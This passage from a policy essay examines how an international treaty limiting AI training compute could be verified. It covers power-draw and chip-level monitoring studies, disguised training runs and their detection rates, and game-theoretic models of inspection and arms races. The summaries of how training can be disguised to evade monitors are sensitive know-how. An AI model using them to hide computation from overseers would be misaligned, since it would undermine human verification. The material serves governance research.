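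A limit on computation keeps models from acquiring a dangerous ability only if they need more computation than the limit allows, and the amount they need has been falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability drops by a factor of three each year as developers find better algorithms. At that rate, it would drop by a factor of about 240 in five years, and a model that takes 100,000 chips 145 days to train today would take 1,000 of the same chips about two months. This rate may not hold, and progress can come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

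Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, makes it harder to judge a training run by how much computation it uses. Developers usually apply it to an existing model, so it can add a new ability with much less computation than the original run. For this reason, the draft treaty bans such further training above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its main limit. Much of the work is generating attempts, which is the same kind of computation as answering users' questions, so training a model is harder to distinguish from using one than it once was.

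Models can also do better on hard problems if they compute for longer before answering. OpenAI's o-series made this approach prominent in 2024. A limit on training does not restrict this later computation, so two states that trained models of the same size could get quite different abilities from them.

To keep restraining the same abilities, the parties would have to lower the threshold over time, and each reduction would make violations harder to see. A limit of 10²⁷ might catch only runs that need an industrial site, but a few years later the parties might need a limit of 10²⁵. An agreement that was reasonably verifiable at signing could become unverifiable even if neither side hid anything. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on better algorithms partly for this reason.

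### Limits on purpose, method and military use

Some of what governments fear has little to do with the size of a training run. A run meant to produce a system that designs its own successors could equally produce a good programming assistant, since designing AI systems is largely programming. Chip counts and satellite images would look the same in both cases, so verifiers would need to see the code, the training data or the developer's plans, or hear from someone who had seen them.

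Rules about methods have the same difficulty. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would check that permitted medium-sized runs used only approved methods, which would require reading the code. Some forbidden research might involve no large run, only people thinking and experimenting on a few chips. Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to detect it.

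Limits on military use are probably the hardest to check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates whether states could verify several kinds of agreement today and after five years of serious effort. For rules on computation in data centres, the ratings are "no" today and "yes" after five years. For AI-enabled weapons, they are "very limited" and "limited", because weapons move around and armies keep their software secret. The understanding on human control that Bessent described falls into this group.

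A limit on the size of a training run at least gives verifiers something physical to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, argues that much of the verification work is the same whatever the rule, because verifiers must first establish which models, data and code a developer used and can then run whatever tests the agreement calls for. That may well be right once verifiers have access, but without access they could check a limit on size only poorly and a limit on purpose hardly at all.

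### Proposals for checking with the other side's help

According to Baker and colleagues, verifiers have to confirm both that a state's declared computations are what it says they are and that it is not running others in secret. Their working paper describes six largely independent "layers" of evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that record data such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

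The sensors would support spot checks. An operator would declare the program and data behind each job. Verifiers would choose parts of the job to rerun on a small cluster of computers that both sides trusted, and compare the results. They would then add up the chip-hours the declared jobs needed and use the sensors to check whether enough capacity was left over for a forbidden run.

The lower the threshold, the more exact these accounts must be. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has about 88 million chip-hours a year. The run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs some 350 million, so it could not be completed there within a year. The run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700,000, less than 1 per cent of the total, so verifiers would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chip-hours to rule it out. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone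 only weakly constrain the amount of hidden computation, although further access tightens the constraint considerably.

Some layers are closer to ready than others. States could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly soon, but these work only if someone who knows about a violation reports it or lies unconvincingly. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the chip features, taps and sensors. Nobody has yet built the trusted clusters or settled how to check that a finished chip matches its published design. The working paper outlines a plausible answer to every problem it identifies, but many of these answers have not been put into practice. The paper had not been peer reviewed.

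Harack and colleagues reach a similar view from deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that small data centres will be able to train large models together and that armies will use AI for secret work. They propose purpose-built checking devices inside data centres and a separate data centre that both states have examined and trust. This shared centre would test whether computations followed the rules without revealing their contents. They think the system could work within a few years, but only after major investment. They say a state's own satellites and spies can show the broad shape of a rival's activities but can't reliably show what its computers are doing.

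A chip could also enforce the rules itself. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to monitor data going in and out, block forbidden work, and disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They warned that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research, though inspectors with enough physical access could often do the same job in the meantime.

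The draft treaty relies on that physical access. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the upper limit but only 18 days to reach the lower one. Inspectors would initially have continuous access to the chips at monitored sites.

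These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times their proposed ceiling of 10²⁴. They prefer to err on the low side because nobody knows at what size models become dangerous. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only four set a ceiling, and the other three ceilings are 10²⁵, 10²⁷ and 10²⁷. Verifying a ceiling of 10²⁷ mostly involves sites that satellites can find, whereas a ceiling of 10²⁴ would require monitoring every small cluster and searching thoroughly for hidden ones.

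Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they list several weaknesses. Progress in algorithms could undermine it, as could a new kind of AI that needed far less computation. Verification might leak sensitive information, and the political will does not yet exist. They also doubt that voluntary declarations of existing chips would reassure anyone, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some. Koopmanschap and Barten find a similar gap across the eight proposals, which give more attention to monitoring known sites than to finding unknown ones.

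### Tests and pilots in 2026

Until recently there was little evidence of how well any of these instruments worked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) pointed out that power use alone could not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study had measured the method's false-alarm rate. Several tests since then have begun to supply the missing figures.

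For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and their program distinguished training, use of a trained model, and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a program that had learned from the other three. These programs caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule they designed with the fourth disguise in mind raised detection of it to at least 98 per cent.

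Verifiers are more likely to get a power meter on the cable into a building than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates such a meter. The chips in a large training run compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The simulated meter detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise in the study often worked for five minutes at a time, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87 per cent of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, disguising a run also took about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation to get the same result.

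If these figures held in a real data centre, a government that saw a 10 per cent chance of a forbidden run at one site could lower its estimate to about 1.4 per cent after one day without an alarm, by the method used earlier for test bans. But the figures come from a simulation, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the meter. A meter also cannot detect runs at sites that the verifiers have not found.

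Both of those methods look for signs of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes recording the current drawn by one H200 during permitted work and using a program to flag any departure from the recordings. In a day's test, the program detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour, so a working system would have to wait until the program flagged many chips at once. If the recordings are incomplete or corrupt, the program may miss training without any sign of a fault. Testing it with known training exposes some of these faults but not all. The model in the experiment was also tiny by current standards.

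Two companies have begun somewhat larger pilots, which they describe in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware firm, says it is building a system that taps the network connections in a rack of H200s and reruns samples of the work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, says it is fitting racks of H100 servers with instruments for a team of testers to attack. The testers have government funding, control the test plan, and publish their failures as well as their successes. A rack holds at most a few dozen of these chips, so even a successful pilot would not show whether the methods work on 100,000. In all these trials, the chips' owners also agreed to the monitoring.

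## Why states refuse inspection even when they comply

Premise 3 holds that the American and Chinese governments, unlike the owners of the chips in the 2026 trials, would refuse close monitoring. States sometimes turn inspectors away because they are breaking their promises, but a state that is complying may do so too. Iraq kept obstructing weapons inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes because it feared that the inspectors would help the United States overthrow Saddam Hussein.

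The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse inspection because access that proves compliance also reveals secrets an adversary can use. They call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should usually prefer an agreement that leaves their relative strength where a race would have left it. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they rarely reach one, since a state could remove that fear by allowing inspection if doing so were safe.

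### A model of arming and monitoring

In their model, state B might arm and state A wants to prevent it. They divide something worth one unit per period, and the game can go on indefinitely. Each period, A either offers B a share or ends the game by taking a costly step against it, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms build-up. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it then decides whether to spend money on arming. If B succeeds in arming, A finds out at once and has to offer B more from then on. If B fails, A has some chance of detecting the attempt, and a better chance if B has admitted monitors.

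In this model, A never mistakes compliance for cheating. Coe and Vaynman say a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, though a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain because A would sometimes punish B when B had complied.

For AI, arming would mean carrying out a forbidden training run, and success would mean having a finished model. Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state reveals its strength to gain leverage in bargaining. This assumption fits AI badly, because a state with a secret model might prefer to use it quietly, for instance to break into its rival's computers.

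Without an agreement, B arms, and A either tolerates this, arms in response, or attacks. B also keeps monitors out. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman point out that B does this because anything the monitors learned would help A in a conflict, not to hide its arming, which A expects anyway.

### Deals that need no access

In a closed deal, A relies on its own satellites, sensors and spies. It rewards B for restraint with a larger share and withdraws the reward if it catches B cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that such a deal is possible exactly when

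δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where

- δ is the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now;
- λ is the probability that one period of arming succeeds;
- τ is the probability that A's own monitoring detects an attempt in that period;
- S is the surplus, meaning what the two states together save by having the deal;
- k is what one period of arming costs B;
- G is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished.

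The right-hand side is B's temptation, which is the expected gain from a period of arming minus its cost. The left-hand side is what B risks by arming. S is the most A can offer as a reward, and B loses it if the arming succeeds, since A then knows B has armed, or if the arming fails and A detects the attempt.

With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2 and S = 2, the left-hand side is 0.19 + 1.71τ. If B gains 5 from successful cheating, the right-hand side is 0.275, so A must catch at least about 5 per cent of attempts per period. If B gains 15, the right-hand side is 1.225, and A must catch at least about 61 per cent. The last two rows of the table change one more value each.

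| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Chance of success per period (λ) | Surplus from the deal (S) | Detection needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 2 | about 5% |
| 15 | 0.1 | 2 | about 61% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2 | about 49% |
| 15 | 0.1 | 4 | about 25% |

A deal is much harder to police when states can arm quickly, even if they would gain only a modest advantage. The more damage an arms race would do, the easier a deal is to keep, because both sides have more to lose.

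These figures are illustrative, and some of the values depend on one another in the full model. S and G are both measured against what B would get without the deal, which can depend on how much B would gain by arming and how likely it is to succeed. For instance, if A would tolerate B's arming, the surplus is only what B would have spent on it, about 1.4 with these values instead of 2. The 5 and 61 per cent figures show how sharply the requirement can rise with the stakes, but they are not estimates for a treaty on AI.

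### Deals that need access

If A's own monitoring falls short, B can admit inspectors or hand over data. This is an open deal, and it has to meet two conditions. The first is much like the inequality above, but with the higher detection rate that access brings. The second is that neither side would do better by walking away. A could use what its inspectors learned to attack or to build up its own arms, while B could expel the inspectors and arm openly. If these two options are together worth more than everything the states have to divide, no split will keep both in the deal.

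Suppose first that inspectors learn nothing useful except whether B is complying. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is then always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. If monitoring is perfect and B cheats, A knows immediately and can respond just as it would have without a deal. So A loses nothing by signing, and both sides save the cost of the race. For premise 4, this means that high stakes alone do not rule out an agreement, though they increase the access inspectors need.

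The proof assumes that a single period of arming is unlikely to succeed, so that A can react in time. That is reasonable for missiles, which take years to build. But a large data centre could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within hours, and few governments respond that quickly. The proof also assumes that enough access would reveal any violation, which present methods cannot guarantee for AI.

If inspectors also learn other secrets, B can give them only limited access. In the example with a gain of 15, the whole dispute is worth 20. If an arms race would leave A with 16 and B with 2, with the other 2 lost, the second condition fails when access raises what A can expect from a race above about 16.7. If the access needed to catch 61 per cent of attempts would raise it to 17, no level of access satisfies both states. Access limited enough to avoid tempting A to exploit what it had learned would leave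 A unsure of B's compliance.

The severity of the trade-off depends on what else inspectors would find. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be mild where private firms own the sites and the press already reports most of what happens there, and severe where the army runs the sites and the government conceals much else. A state may also be hiding weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections under a general disarmament treaty partly because they might reveal that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers worried that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

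The appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, which is closer to the US–China case. Coe and Vaynman find that a trade-off too severe for either side prevents a deal. So the United States could be willing to open its data centres and still get no deal if Beijing thought it had too much to lose, or vice versa.

The study draws its evidence from Iraq, the period between the world wars and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. It finds that officials in each case refused inspections for fear of what else inspectors would see. The cases were chosen for variety, so it is hard to tell from them how often this fear was decisive. The study also relies on what officials said at the time, and an official who dislikes a treaty has good reason to exaggerate the danger of spies.

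### How the superpowers came to accept inspectors

The talks on intermediate-range missiles are a useful test because the same two states first rejected inspections and then agreed to them within a few years. The missiles were carried on launchers that could move at night, so neither side trusted its satellites to count them. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it believed the inspectors would study its other weapons.

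Washington later found that it could not accept its own proposal. Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in the United States, where they might have learned about stealth technology and radar. Officials began calling it the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the factory that made the breakfast cereal. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections during the Cold War that it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. For the same reason, a government's public offer to open its AI laboratories would be weak evidence that it was willing to do so.

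Between 1985 and 1987 the Americans found a narrower way to check compliance. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled both the SS-20, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. The missiles had the same first stage, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the plant's exit that measured the second stage inside its closed canister and revealed little else. The Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but Washington judged the remaining risk acceptable.

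Soviet leaders, meanwhile, stopped believing their generals. At a Politburo meeting on conventional forces in August 1986, the chief of the General Staff, Sergei Akhromeev, objected that inspectors would find weak and disorganised divisions and "see all that shame". The political members outvoted him, having decided that inspectors would embarrass the army but do little to change the balance of power. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister at the time, later wrote that the resistance to inspections had mainly been meant to hide "our weaknesses and inadequacies".

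At Reykjavik in October 1986, the Soviet side accepted intrusive inspection in principle, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and the two leaders agreed to keep 100 warheads each on intermediate-range missiles. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019) describes proposals the following year for still more intrusive inspections, most of them from the Soviet side. The Americans were now more cautious. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reported that they dropped a plan to station inspectors at missile plants to police the limit of 100 once a complete ban seemed likely. A spokeswoman explained that cheating is easier to detect "if there are no missiles around".

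The treaty that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987 in the end provided for resident inspectors at Votkinsk and at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* also describes short-notice inspections, which negotiators designed to protect forces and intelligence sites that the treaty did not cover. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet*. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violating the treaty.

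Coe and Vaynman take this as a case in which the trade-off became mild and a deal followed. Gorbachev may instead have wanted a treaty for other reasons and overruled his generals to get one. Either way, a refusal that had looked permanent lasted only a few years, which counts against treating premise 3 as a fixed fact about great powers. The technical solution may be harder to repeat. The scanner worked because one simple measurement separated the banned missile from the permitted one. A similar measurement might work for a limit on the size of a training run, but probably not for a limit on its purpose. A compute threshold would also let smaller runs continue in the same buildings, whereas a complete ban on missiles nearly eliminated the permitted activity.

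### Where AI data centres fit

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts them on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how developers make it, where they deploy it, and how quickly a state can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology, and it tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper. A state needs closer monitoring to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, and that monitoring reveals more about everything else when integration is high.

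They examined 24 military technologies, some of which changed position over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles (long-range missiles from about 1970) | States rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Intrusive inspection of a narrow activity (nuclear fuel production) | The "dead zone", with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones) |

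Of the five cases in the dead zone, only biological weapons are covered by an agreement, and that ban has no means of verification. Satellites entered the zone during the 1970s. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States replied that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify this. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that inspections intrusive enough to verify a ban might reveal too much about other American activities in space.

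Nuclear power is also hard to tell apart from a weapons programme, yet many states accept inspectors in their reactors and enrichment plants. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the isolation of nuclear technology. A nuclear plant contains little else, so inspectors learn almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear ones, and it saw an advantage in proving to Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

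Military and civilian uses of AI data centres are hard to tell apart, because the same chips can train both kinds of model and an operator can switch between them without changing the hardware. A compute threshold partly avoids this problem, since verifiers would only have to tell large training runs from small ones, whatever their purpose.

Military and civilian uses of AI are highly integrated. Daley notes that a single cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Governments could reduce this exposure by confining large runs to sites that do nothing else, much as nuclear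 plants are kept separate from other facilities, but companies would lose the freedom to move work between sites.

Data centres therefore fall in or near the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe place military AI there and expect efforts to control it to fail. They suggest that states limit how others use such technologies instead of what they possess, but concede that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. Their prediction deserves some caution because it extrapolates from a handful of cases. Their data also leave out technologies that are only components of weapons, such as microprocessors, and so contain no close equivalent of a limit on computing. Daley is less pessimistic and places large clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, because they need so much power, cooling and specialised hardware.

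### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argued in August 2026 that better instruments could make agreement on AI harder to reach, even though one might expect them to let verifiers detect more while intruding less. He describes a loop in which an improvement in one part of verification can worsen another.

1. The inspected state fears what its rival could infer from the data it hands over, so it restricts them.
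2. With less data, the monitoring state is less sure that the other is complying.
3. It analyses the data it has with better tools, often AI systems. These recover some of the lost ability to detect cheating, but they also make it harder for the inspected state to know what else it is giving away.
4. Politicians and officials whose consent the agreement needs point to the remaining uncertainty and demand a higher standard of proof.
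5. Meeting that standard takes more access, which brings back the original fear.

Harmless-looking data could reveal a good deal. A series of summary reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, power consumption and job advertisements. The monitoring state can also keep the data and reanalyse them a few years later with better systems, so a cautious government would judge the risk by what its rival might eventually learn.

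In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis with the same access has two effects. It makes the monitoring state more likely to catch a violation, and it improves that state's prospects in a conflict, which alarms the inspected state. The room for agreement shrinks only if the second effect outweighs the first. Daley gives good reasons to think it might, but doesn't give a case in which anyone has measured both effects.

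The loop also depends on the monitoring state needing the other side's cooperation. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an earlier article by Vaynman, argues that better satellites make agreements more likely because states will use them to spy with or without a treaty, so the treaty adds no new danger. Satellites made limits on long-range missiles possible in this way. A sensor that could recognise a forbidden training run from orbit would therefore make an agreement more likely, while one that has to sit inside the data centre might make it less likely.

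Vaynman assessed AI as a monitoring tool and concluded that using it would make agreements less likely. Her main reason was that AI lacks what she calls demonstrable control, the ability to show the inspected state exactly what a tool has collected. A host can choose where a camera points and how sharp its images are, but it cannot stop a human inspector from looking around or find out afterwards what he remembers. AI analysis offers even less demonstrable control because its workings are secret and hard to predict. A government that explained them to reassure its rival would reveal its own secrets.

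### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

The best answer to Daley is to let inspectors confirm compliance without seeing the secrets. For nuclear warheads, scientists have developed "information barriers", which show the inspector only whether a measured object passed. They have also studied zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm that two warheads are the same without revealing their design. An AI chip could similarly produce a cryptographic record of its work, which verifiers could use to check that the work stayed below the limit without seeing the model, the data or the code.

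If this worked completely, it would overturn premise 3. Access would no longer help the monitoring state in a conflict, and Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible in that case. The scanner at Votkinsk shows that even a partial separation can be enough. The scanner did not end suspicion, though, and Soviet officials later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed.

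Daley accepts the aim and calls it "filterability". In his version, technical experts would test in advance what each method leaks, including when someone repeats a query many times or combines the answers with other data. The inspected state could check what the verifiers had collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks. He regards it as conjecture that the same can be done across a whole treaty, against a hostile intelligence service.

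The technology raises doubts beyond its immaturity. Each state would have to trust devices that its rival might have tampered with, and the inspected state would have to let them run beside its most valuable computers. Coe and Vaynman think a neutral organisation could in principle get around the trade-off by holding the devices and reporting only violations. In practice, each state would have to believe that the organisation would report cheating and that its rival had not infiltrated it, as the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Cryptographic proofs also would not help verifiers find hidden computers.

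The information needed to prove compliance is also sometimes secret. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* gives the example of a treaty that requires a state to disclose its military bases. This gives the other side a list of targets, and no filter could remove that information from the disclosure. A list of every large collection of AI chips would create a similar problem. Outsiders already know roughly how many chips exist, but not which buildings hold most of them. A government that expects those buildings to matter in a war could refuse to disclose their locations even if it were keeping its promise in every one.

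## How a small doubt can lead both sides to build

Without full access to each other's data centres, the United States and China would each have some doubt about the other's compliance. According to Premise 4, they could tolerate very little doubt, because falling behind a secret violator would be so damaging. The Coe–Vaynman model does not test that claim, since it concerns a state that wants to arm and holds back only for fear of getting caught. Premise 4 also covers a state that would rather comply but fears that its rival won't.

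### Two games

Suppose each state decides whether to build a forbidden model without knowing what the other has decided. If neither builds, each gets 0. Building reduces a state's payoff by *c*, which covers the money, the effort and the risk that the model itself causes a disaster. If only one state builds, it gains *g* from its lead and the other loses *d*. The table shows the payoffs for the United States in each case, and China's are symmetric.

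| | China refrains | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US refrains** | 0 | −*d* |
| **US builds** | *g* − *c* | −*c* |

Let *c* be 2 and *d* be 11. If *g* is 3, a lead is worth more than it costs, and the United States does better by building whether or not China does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if China refrains, and −2 instead of −11 if China builds. The same is true of China, so they face a prisoner's dilemma in which both build and get −2, although both would get 0 if neither built.

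If *g* is only 1, building alone gives −1, which is worse than mutual restraint. The United States now wants to refrain if China refrains and to build if China builds. This game is the stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Some writers call it a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both countries refrain and one in which both build.

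Either game can end in a race that both states regret, but only the stag hunt can produce an accidental one, because a state in that game would break its promise only if it doubted that the other was complying. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would break its promise even if it were certain of the other's compliance.

The political scientist Robert Jervis used the stag hunt in 1978 to analyse the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. Most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence, so a state that sees its neighbour arming has reason to arm too. Jervis thought such spirals happened partly because leaders did not understand them. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) point out that if both sides knew they were in a stag hunt, it is unclear why rational leaders could not refrain from arming.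 They propose uncertainty about the other side's motives as the explanation.

### The tolerable doubt

Let *p* be the probability, in the eyes of the United States, that China is building. If the United States refrains, it loses *d* with probability *p*, so it can expect −*pd*. If it builds, it pays *c* for certain and gains *g* only if China refrains, so it can expect (1 − *p*)*g* − *c*. Building is the better choice when

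(1 − *p*)*g* − *c* > −*pd*, which rearranges to *p* > (*c* − *g*)/(*d* − *g*).

With *c* = 2 and *g* = 1, the tolerable doubt is 10 per cent if *d* is 11 and 1 per cent if *d* is 101. In the earlier example of monitoring that catches half of all cheating, officials still had a doubt of about 5.5 per cent after a quiet year. They would therefore keep the promise if *d* is 11 but break it if *d* is 101.

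Premise 4 is right that higher stakes shrink the tolerable doubt, as long as only *d* rises. But the cost of building, *c*, may rise too, especially if a hurried project could end in disaster. The tolerable doubt depends on how much worse it is to fall behind than to race. With *d* at 101 and *c* at 50, a state would tolerate a doubt of 49 per cent.

A government needs less doubt about its rival to justify hedging than to justify building. If a hedge lowers the government's payoff by 0.1 and its only benefit is to fully prevent a loss of 11, it is worth having once the doubt exceeds about 0.9 per cent. Real hedges give only partial protection, but a government could easily have enough doubt to hedge and too little to start a forbidden run.

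### How suspicion spreads

The calculation so far takes *p* as given. But China is making the same calculation about the United States, and each knows the other is making it. Baliga and Sjöström show that this can make an arms race certain even when the initial doubt is tiny.

In the model, each state knows its own cost of building but not its rival's. The cost is partly political and psychological, so a leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons has a lower cost. A state whose cost is below *g* is a committed builder, meaning it builds regardless of what its rival does.

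Suppose that *g* = 1 and *d* = 11, and that each state thinks its rival's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0.9 to 10. About 1 per cent of these possible rivals, or "types", are committed builders. A state with a cost of 1.05 would rather refrain if its rival did, but it will build if it sees more than a 0.5 per cent chance that its rival will build. The committed builders alone are enough to exceed that threshold. The same reasoning leads every type with a cost below 1.11 to build, which raises the share of builders to 2.3 per cent. Types with costs up to 1.23 then build too, and so on.

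| Steps of reasoning | Share that builds, costs from 0.9 to 10 | Share that builds, costs from 0.9 to 12.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 17% | 4.2% |
| 20 | 62% | 4.9% |
| 25 | 100% | 4.9% |

If costs range from 0.9 to 10, the reasoning spreads until every type builds, even one with a cost of 10, which could have tolerated a doubt of 90 per cent. This is the only stable outcome. If costs range from 0.9 to 12.9, the spread stops when 5 per cent of types build, because a doubt of 5 per cent leads only types with costs below 1.5 to build, and those make up that 5 per cent.

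The wider range stops the contagion because it includes types with costs above 11, which would rather fall behind than build. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) shows that when costs are evenly distributed, the contagion stops before reaching every type only if such types exist. Premise 4, that falling behind would be ruinous, more or less rules them out and also speeds up the contagion. If *d* is 101 and costs run from 0.9 to 10, every type builds after three steps.

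The 2004 article gives a more general condition for costs that run from zero to some maximum below *d*. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that the rival's cost is below *c*. Both sides are certain to build, however small the gain from building alone, if

*F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*.

A state with cost *c* that expects every lower-cost type to build can expect to lose *F*(*c*)*d* if it refrains. Under the condition, this loss is at least as large as the cost of building, so the state builds too. An even spread of costs satisfies the condition. If low-cost types are rare enough, the condition fails, and for a small enough gain there is a stable outcome in which some types refrain. Where costs start above zero, as in the table, a race is certain if *F*(*c*)(*d* − *g*) + *g* − *c* stays above zero. The narrower range passes this test, but the wider one fails at a cost of 1.5.

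The result has two weaknesses as a forecast. First, it takes 25 steps of reasoning for everyone to build, and after five steps only 7 per cent of types do. Governments that think only two or three moves ahead might never get far in that reasoning. Second, the result requires both sides to be quite uncertain about each other's motives. If even one state could make its motives plain, restraint by both would be possible. For example, if everyone knew that China's cost was 3, China could safely refrain, because only 1.1 per cent of American types are committed builders. Every other American type could then refrain as well.

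### Why unverifiable talk can work

Baliga and Sjöström's other result is much more hopeful. They prove that if the gain from building alone is small enough, so that committed builders are very rare, exchanging messages before deciding can reduce the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero. This holds even though nobody can check the messages, sending them doesn't directly affect either state's payoffs, and every type wants its rival to refrain and would presumably say whatever achieves that. They consider an arms treaty without an enforcement authority to be "pure cheap-talk" of this kind, and an unverifiable red line would be another example.

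In this outcome the types fall into three groups. "Very tough" types have the lowest costs and include the committed builders. "Fairly tough" types have somewhat higher costs and want above all to match their rival. "Normal" types, the great majority, are reluctant to build. The fairly tough types send a hawkish message and everyone else sends a dovish one.

| Messages | What happens |
|---|---|
| Both dovish | Normal types refrain, very tough types build |
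| Both hawkish | Neither builds |
| One of each | Both build |

Sending a hawkish message lets a fairly tough state predict what its rival will do, even though the message sounds self-defeating. If the rival's message is also hawkish, both refrain, and otherwise both build. A normal state finds building too expensive to accept that second outcome, so it sends a dovish message and takes a small risk that a dovish-sounding rival will build. A very tough state also sends a dovish message, because it hopes to build while its rival refrains.

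So a state can believe a dovish message without believing that everyone who sends one is honest. In the contagion, suspicion spreads from the very tough types to the fairly tough ones, and from them to the rest. Once the fairly tough types have identified themselves, suspicion can no longer spread through them, and a normal state that hears a dovish message has only the very tough types to fear. Sometimes the message will come from one of them, which will build anyway. Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of cheap talk can both prevent an otherwise certain arms race and eliminate these betrayals, because a state committed to building has no reason to reveal itself.

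The proof does not establish how rare committed builders have to be. The figures below come from solving the article's equations with *d* = 11 and costs spread evenly from 0 to 10. They are for the more peaceful of two possible outcomes. Without talk, both sides would be certain to build in every row.

| Gain from building alone | Committed builders | Chance that at least one side builds after talk |
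|---|---|---|
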